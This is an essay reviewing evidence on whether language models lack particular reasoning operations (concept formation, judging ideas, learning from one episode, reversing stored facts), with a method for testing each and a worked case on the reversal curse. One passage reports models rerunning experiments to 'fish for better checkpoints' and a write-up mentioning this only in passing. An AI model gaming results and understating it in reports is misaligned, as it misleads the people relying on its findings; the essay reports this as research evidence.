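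Still, concept formation isn't known to require any information that a model can't get. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo reviews how people learn without observing anything new, for instance by explaining something to themselves or comparing two cases. She concludes that AI systems can learn this way too.

By September 2026, some observers thought that AI mathematics contained no new concepts. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* called all of it "conceptually stale", including OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and described it as very laborious constructions assembled from known pieces by known methods. A commenter suggested testing this by how long experts need to follow the work. Great mathematics takes even experts days or weeks, the commenter argued, because they first have to build up new ways of thinking, but the commenter thought that mathematicians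 with the right background could understand the AI results at once. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's Noam Brown had said that one of the company's models wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

These judgments came before the results of October and November. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her account directly contradicts the idea that models can only assemble known pieces.

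The model also seems to have had little human help. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of three hours' worth of computation for each solution it found. The prompt did contain one useful instruction, to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open".

A new construction isn't necessarily a new concept, because a concept has to be useful beyond a single proof, and that takes time to find out. The proposed test also becomes harder to apply to results like these. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that leading mathematicians were starting to understand it after others cut it to as few as 76,000. Readers may work through it slowly because its ideas are unfamiliar, or because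 it is long and badly organised.

Defector makes the related point that mathematicians, by struggling with old problems, develop a taste for which techniques are promising and which questions to ask next. OpenAI's model got its questions from people, so the October results are good evidence about whether a model can find what a proof needs, but little evidence about whether it would have invented the questions.

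Tests on AI research have gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous count, but 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. The technique also seems to have copied older ones. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

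The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had agents work on a research task without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that helped resembled something already in the literature. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two strongest available, met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its staff. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

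### Judging a half-formed thought

Verification checks a finished step against a criterion. Much of human thinking also requires an earlier judgment, while an idea is still vague, about whether it is worth more time. Psychologists know that people have feelings that can guide such judgments. In 1965, Joseph Hart showed that people who can't recall an answer can often tell whether they would recognise it. But Metcalfe and Wiebe's results suggest that these feelings are least reliable on problems that need insight.

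The essay on ten-year timelines treats the ability to assess ideas as the central difference between people and models. It divides intellectual work between a thought generator, which produces ideas unconsciously, and a thought assessor, which weighs them deliberately. It argues that language models have only the generator, with no specialised part for assessment, so they have to assess ideas by generating more text. Its rough guess was that the best models of early 2025 could manage about four dependent steps. Lee's room-swap test shows that this number is long out of date, but tracking swaps doesn't require judging a vague idea.

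Recent results on self-assessment are mixed. Cao and colleagues found in 2026 that models could tell hard problems from easy ones but were poor at picking out their best attempt at a given problem. In Hong's tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work. Owen and Bye's transcripts suggest that bad results don't always come from poor judgment. Both models in the transcripts reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their methods look better, and recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Claude Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it could evidently assess its own work well enough at that point. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing.

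The success of Chen and colleagues' small predictor suggests that a model's internal states can contain information about whether a line of thought is promising before there is an answer to check. However, the experiment needed a separate network to extract this information, and the models were tiny by current standards.

A model with enough computation can also do without early judgment. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes ten hours to follow to the end. A mathematician who can recognise a dead end after one hour will abandon 9.5 approaches on average before reaching the right one, and so will need 19.5 hours, compared with 105 hours if they had to follow every approach to the end. Twenty copies of a model working in parallel could finish in ten hours without recognising dead ends early, provided that a reliable test, such as a proof checker,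 can identify the right answer at the end.

So a weak sense of which ideas are promising would do less harm in mathematics than in work without such a check. The timelines essay predicted that models would do worst on questions where feedback is rare, such as which career or research direction to pursue. Models' strength in proofs and weakness in open-ended research fit that prediction, but they could also have several other explanations, including a lack of training on research.

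### Lasting learning from a single episode

People can learn from a single event. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a teacher ask small children to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The tray was olive-coloured, and the children had never heard the word "chromium". Many of them still remembered something about the word a week later. This ability depends on particular parts of the brain. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still got better with practice at tracing a shape in a mirror. In 1995, James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores single episodes quickly, while the cortex learns slowly from many examples, so that new events don't overwrite old knowledge.

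A language model in ordinary use has no equivalent of that first system in its weights, which don't change while it works. *What LLMs lack* argues that a model therefore can't gradually build up an understanding of a complex problem unless it already has representations close to the ones it needs. A reader commented that a model sometimes explains correctly why its approach is failing and then tries the same thing again. The early-2025 essay on reasoning failures gives an example of this from OpenAI's o1, which repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy in one conversation, although every earlier game was in its context. Current models may well do better.

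Neural networks can learn from one exposure. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that large models routinely memorise whole pages after training on them once, which people can hardly ever do. Models can also learn a good deal from new material in the prompt, including an unfamiliar language from a book. Yet to reach their general abilities, they need orders of magnitude more data than a person does. Gwern thinks nobody has explained this combination well.

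A network can memorise a page without being able to use what it says. For instance, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues' network had learned a fact as a single statement, it couldn't use that fact as the second link in a chain of reasoning. A person who learns that a colleague has moved to Lisbon will use that fact in many situations, such as planning a meeting across time zones. Whether a large model would do the same after one weight update probably depends on how similar those situations are to its training.

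A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposes training a model on data that contains nothing about general relativity, giving it one textbook to study however it likes, and then assigning it research tasks suited to a competent graduate assistant. The commenter expects the model to look up methods and calculate well but fail to set up problems in the right terms. This would test concept formation as well as learning, but it requires training a model from scratch on carefully filtered data.

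This is the only one of the four candidates whose missing piece is known. It is a change to the weights, which developers could make after each task, so the gap comes from how they currently run models. However, the change might damage older abilities or fail to carry over to new situations.

### Great proofs and small failures

A model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence that it can recast a problem only to the extent that a model without this operation would have been less likely to find the proof. Suppose the model is equally likely to have the operation or lack it, and would find the proof 60% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it, by searching more widely. The proof then raises the probability that the model has the operation only from 50% to 60%. Nobody knows the real figures. Moshkovitz's remark makes it less plausible that the model found the proof by searching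 among known constructions, but it leaves open how the model arrived at the new one.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because research has several stages and a model can fail at any of them. Suppose a project needs a good idea, a working program, a sound experiment and a correct reading of the results. A model that gets each right 70% of the time will complete only 24% of projects, even though it can do each step.

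Owen and Bye's follow-up suggests that the earlier models might have failed even if they had thought of the right idea. Newer models had probably seen the paper on the human method during training, so they didn't have to invent anything, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

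The successes and failures also come from different models. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, while Owen and Bye, Prime Intellect and Hong tested publicly available ones. Most of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's run apparently produced no result, so the successes are the best of many attempts.

Even a test designed to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems can mislead. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warns against drawing conclusions about fundamental limits from puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Solving it with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model given 15 discs must write out 32,767 moves, and its failure may have more to do with length than with reasoning.

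Sometimes an operation seems to be missing because of the software running the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a run of ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, in which the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When the software kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The first score alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the model couldn't learn from what it had just tried.

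## How to test which explanation holds

Finding the cause of a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC score takes several tests. The tests that take the least effort to run should come first, because a success there can make the others unnecessary.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say on a particular occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model has the competence for an operation if it can carry it out with its existing weights under suitable conditions, so one failed attempt is evidence only about its performance.

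Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without written reasoning, and 11–12% even with it. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall facts they had stored.

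This distinction is easy to abuse, because someone can excuse any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. Researchers should decide beforehand how much help a prompt may give. If it spells out every step, success shows mainly that the model can follow instructions. The opposite mistake is to credit a model with competence when it has only memorised the answers.

### The tests in order

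The first step is to isolate the operation in a task with no other difficulty. To test comparison, for example, a researcher can ask which of two short numbers is larger, instead of setting a story problem that ends in a comparison. Invented content is best, because the model can't have seen the answers. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of nine models on hacking exercises, the models could recall answers to one public collection from the task descriptions alone, but almost none from another. *MemoReason* (2026) measures the effect of memory by replacing real facts with fictitious ones. Of the questions that the small model OLMo 3 7B Think got right with real facts, it got 17% wrong with invented ones. In the other direction, the figure was 11%. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all nine models in the study.

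The next step is to try to elicit the operation with a plain instruction, then with worked examples, then with written reasoning, and finally with light fine-tuning (a short period of further training). Success means that the operation was present or nearly so. Fine-tuning can also teach an operation, so the test questions need new material, and it helps to count how many examples the model needed. If an untrained network of the same design learns equally fast from the same examples, the model learned the operation from those examples during fine-tuning.

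Elicitation results can also depend on which facts the researcher picks. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. In eleven open models, a simple linear test of a model's internal states before fine-tuning strongly predicted how well the model would generalise afterward.

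If elicitation fails, ask whether the architecture can represent the operation at all. The most direct answer is to write down weights that perform it. Researchers can also write a program in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. This one continues "K7 … K" with 7:

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
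```

The first line corresponds to the attention head that records the preceding token, and the second corresponds to the induction head. The second line uses the result of the first, so two layers are enough. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns such programs into transformer weights. A program alone is weaker evidence than weights because, as Veitsman and colleagues point out, RASP allows some operations on positions that real transformers can't carry out.

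If nobody can find suitable weights, the next step is to look for a proof that none exist. A common method is to show that any solution to the task would also solve a problem already known to be unsolvable in the same setting. Veitsman and colleagues did this for retrieving the character after the last of several identical cues. A C-RASP program for that task could also decide whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*'s, *b*'s and *e*'s is an *a*, which no C-RASP program can do. Transformers can still represent the retrieval task, so this proof is only a reason to expect trouble on inputs longer than those in training.

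To test whether capacity is the limit, researchers can hold the data fixed and vary the network's depth, its width and the number of times it runs its layers, as in Yao and colleagues' sweep on chained facts. Repeating the layers is useful because it adds depth without adding weights. But a larger network may succeed only because it learns faster, so researchers should also retrain the small network with every intermediate result supplied. If it still fails, capacity is the likely cause.

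To test whether the learning path explains a failure, researchers can keep the network fixed and change the data, the order of tasks or the loss. If the same network fails with one kind of training and succeeds with another, as in the multiplication experiment, neither its design nor its size can explain the failure. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports such a comparison. Models trained on one repeated sentence could recall and paraphrase a fact but often failed to apply it or combine it with others, and more repetition did not consistently help. Training on restatements, questions and implications removed most of this weakness.

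Finally, activation patching can help confirm that the operation produces the answer. If a state copied from a second question makes the right answer less likely, the state it replaced mattered, but almost any damage can have that effect. The evidence is stronger if the model switches to the answer that the operation would give for the second question.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What to rule out first |
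|---|---|---|
| Fails unprompted, succeeds when told which operation to use | The model misjudges when to use it | The prompt supplied the method or part of the answer |
| Succeeds on new material after a few training examples | The operation was present or nearly so | Fine-tuning taught it |
| A proof excludes the operation, and failures begin where the proof predicts | The architecture | The proof's assumptions don't fit the real network |
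| Deeper or looped networks succeed, while shallow ones fail even with intermediate results in training | One forward pass is too small | Larger networks simply learned faster |
| The same network fails with one kind of training and succeeds with another | The first kind of training gave no learning path | The new data contained the answers, or split words into different tokens |
| Succeeds on familiar items, fails on equally hard invented ones | Memorised answers or a shortcut | The invented names have more tokens |
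| Answers correctly, but patching the relevant states changes nothing | The model uses another method | The researcher patched the wrong place |

Results from small networks may not hold for language models if the two are trained differently. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that an influential experiment on two-hop questions trained networks to predict only the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token.

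### A worked case: from "A is B" to "what is B?"

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that language models often can't (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023). To isolate this operation, they invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each paraphrased 30 times in the same order. They included another 30 facts in both orders so the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

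| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training data gave a name only before its description, a model prompted with the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. This was true of GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to be the cause.

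In a second test, on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the two names had appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

Not every reversed sentence is a fair test. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes, swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, "Dogs are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals are dogs.

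#### What elicitation brings out

When Berglund and colleagues put a fact of the form "A is B" in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96% of the time. So models can reverse a sentence they are reading, but not a fact stored only in their weights. Misjudging when to reverse a fact can't explain this failure either, because the questions asked directly for the missing name.

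Written reasoning helps, but apparently without the model recalling any fact in reverse. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts and then trained it with rewards to reason about them. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. On pure reversals it did much worse, though better than without reasoning. One question it answered correctly asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, an astronaut and many others, each time going forward from the name to what that person had done.

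The same study illustrates how fine-tuning can teach answers. When the training data included inferences drawn from one set of facts, reversals of those facts improved, but reversals of a second set without added inferences did not.

The results are better for real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had stored. Without written reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of them when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2, and in multiple choice the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two sides of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling the fact when the question is reversed.

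However, a model can pass a multiple-choice test without reversing anything, by looking up each offered name in the forward direction, so recognizing the right answer is weak evidence of reversal. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) used forward lookup deliberately. Their four open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could rarely complete "{parent}'s child is". But when Seo and Lim measured how strongly each of 64 candidate children predicted the parent's name, the best-scoring candidate was a true child 88% of the time. Reasoning can also help for reasons unrelated to reversal. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that it improves the recall of single facts partly by giving the model room to compute, regardless of what the reasoning text says, and partly by bringing up related facts.

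#### Weights that reverse

It is easy to write weights that store a fact in both directions. In a one-layer transformer that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed, attention gives half its weight to the name and half to the relation, and one table of numbers then scores every possible answer. For two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, this table works:

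| Possible answer | Question names Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Bob | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

To find Bob's wife, the network takes half of Bob's column, which gives Alice a score of 10 and everyone else 0. That makes Alice e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as any other name. One layer is therefore enough to represent the answers, so neither the architecture nor a lack of layers can explain a failure in this simple case.

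Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the lower left of the table but not the upper right. Ma and colleagues proved that a model trained on such facts by gradient descent assigns every wife the same probability when asked who a husband's wife is. They also proved that adding statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data fixes this, even though these statements contain no information about who is married to whom.

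Gradient descent on this network favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. In a simplified version with one couple, let *x*, between 0 and 1, be the weight from Bob back to Alice, and let every weight that training requires be 1.

| Training data | Alice's row | Bob's row | Nuclear norm | Smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
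| Forward fact only | 0, *x* | 1, 0 | 1 + *x* | *x* = 0 |
| Forward fact and identities | 1, *x* | 1, 1 | √(4 + (1 − *x*)²) | *x* = 1 |

With the identities, filling in the missing cell makes the two rows the same and the table smaller, so training fills it in.

#### Changing the training

Larger networks also use names with several tokens, which can stop a network from learning to reverse facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained transformers from scratch on many facts in both orders, then tested whether they could reverse other facts they had seen in only one order. When each person was a single symbol, networks with 1 to 18 layers all learned to do this, and depth made little difference. Accuracy was 0.0% at every depth tested when each person had a two-token name.

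Wang and Sun attribute this to the architecture's weakness at binding, because a transformer may represent a person differently when it reads the name and when it predicts it. Changing the design so that the network predicted whole concepts instead of tokens helped. But Ma and colleagues got an ordinary model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to answer about half of its reversal questions by adding sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the new training data. That data contained no reversed facts. With forward facts alone, the same model stayed near zero. The architecture may make reversal harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent models from learning it, even for names with two tokens.

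This experiment also contains three of the confounds in the results table. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names, so a researcher who had tried only long names might have concluded that the operation was unlearnable. Early in training, the model took the shortcut of repeating the name in the question ("The wife of Bob is Bob"). The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice", which works in the one-layer network, had no effect on Llama, so the small model's result did not carry over to the larger one.

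Reversed training data helps most directly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases kept the original order, which would explain why they didn't help.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal depends on training the model to predict the name that the reverse question asks for. They had models reconstruct sentences with words blanked out, which raised reversal accuracy on invented celebrities to 45% in Gemma 3 4B. When the blanks never included that name, accuracy was 0%. Ordinary training on "A is B" doesn't provide this practice either, because it rewards predicting B from A and never A from B. Training a model to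 produce the name isn't always enough, however, since Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained their model to produce the invented names at random, and it still failed without reasoning.

These results make the learning path the best explanation for the failure, but they don't show that successful models have learned a general way to reverse facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't reliably identify such pairs. The models seem to have stored each fact twice. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes similar causal evidence that editing a model's forward association can leave its reverse answer unchanged. A linear classifier might miss a shared reversing step, so activation patching could test whether some models use one.

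#### The comparison with people

People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but they don't fail as completely as models do. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught 72 people and three open models from 2024 an invented ranking of five famous people by chess skill. Each lesson compared two neighbours in the ranking, always in the same order. The 54 people who learned the lessons well enough then answered 90% of true-or-false questions correctly, or 86% when the ranking put Elvis Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models got 79% and 73%, and on reversed comparisons they did no better than guessing.

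Many of the people had combined the separate lessons into one ranked list, and they were almost perfect on every type of question. The others took longer to answer reversed comparisons than the ones they had learned, so they probably recalled a lesson and reversed it when asked. That is closer to a model reversing a fact in its prompt than to a model answering from its weights in a single pass. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore exist because people had time to think.

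Seo and Lim's results from October 2026 suggest that the failure persists in small models. When they fine-tuned small models without any parent-to-child answers, accuracy on parent-to-child questions stayed below 3%. GPT-5's 9-point gap is the best recent evidence about large models, but it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still have a gap.

### Tests that closed models don't allow

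Outsiders can run the isolation and prompting tests on any model they can query. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is how Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3. But a customer can't change the depth or width of a closed model, run its layers again, repeat its pretraining with different data or a different loss, or read and replace its internal states. Outsiders also can't check directly for contamination without the training data. Proofs and hand-built weights need only a description of the architecture, but developers often keep that private.

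Even the prompting tests depend on the provider. To measure recall without reasoning, Calderon and colleagues set the models' reasoning budget to zero and had to trust that this turned reasoning off. They also couldn't inspect the models' internals, so they defined storage by what a model could complete. Developers can run the full set of tests on their own models, and Anthropic ran part of it when it traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-hop answers.

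Outsiders can still run the internal tests on an open model and check whether a closed model fails on the same items. If the closed model also reversed facts more easily for people with one-token names than for people with three-token names, the cause would probably be similar in both models, though other causes could produce the same pattern.
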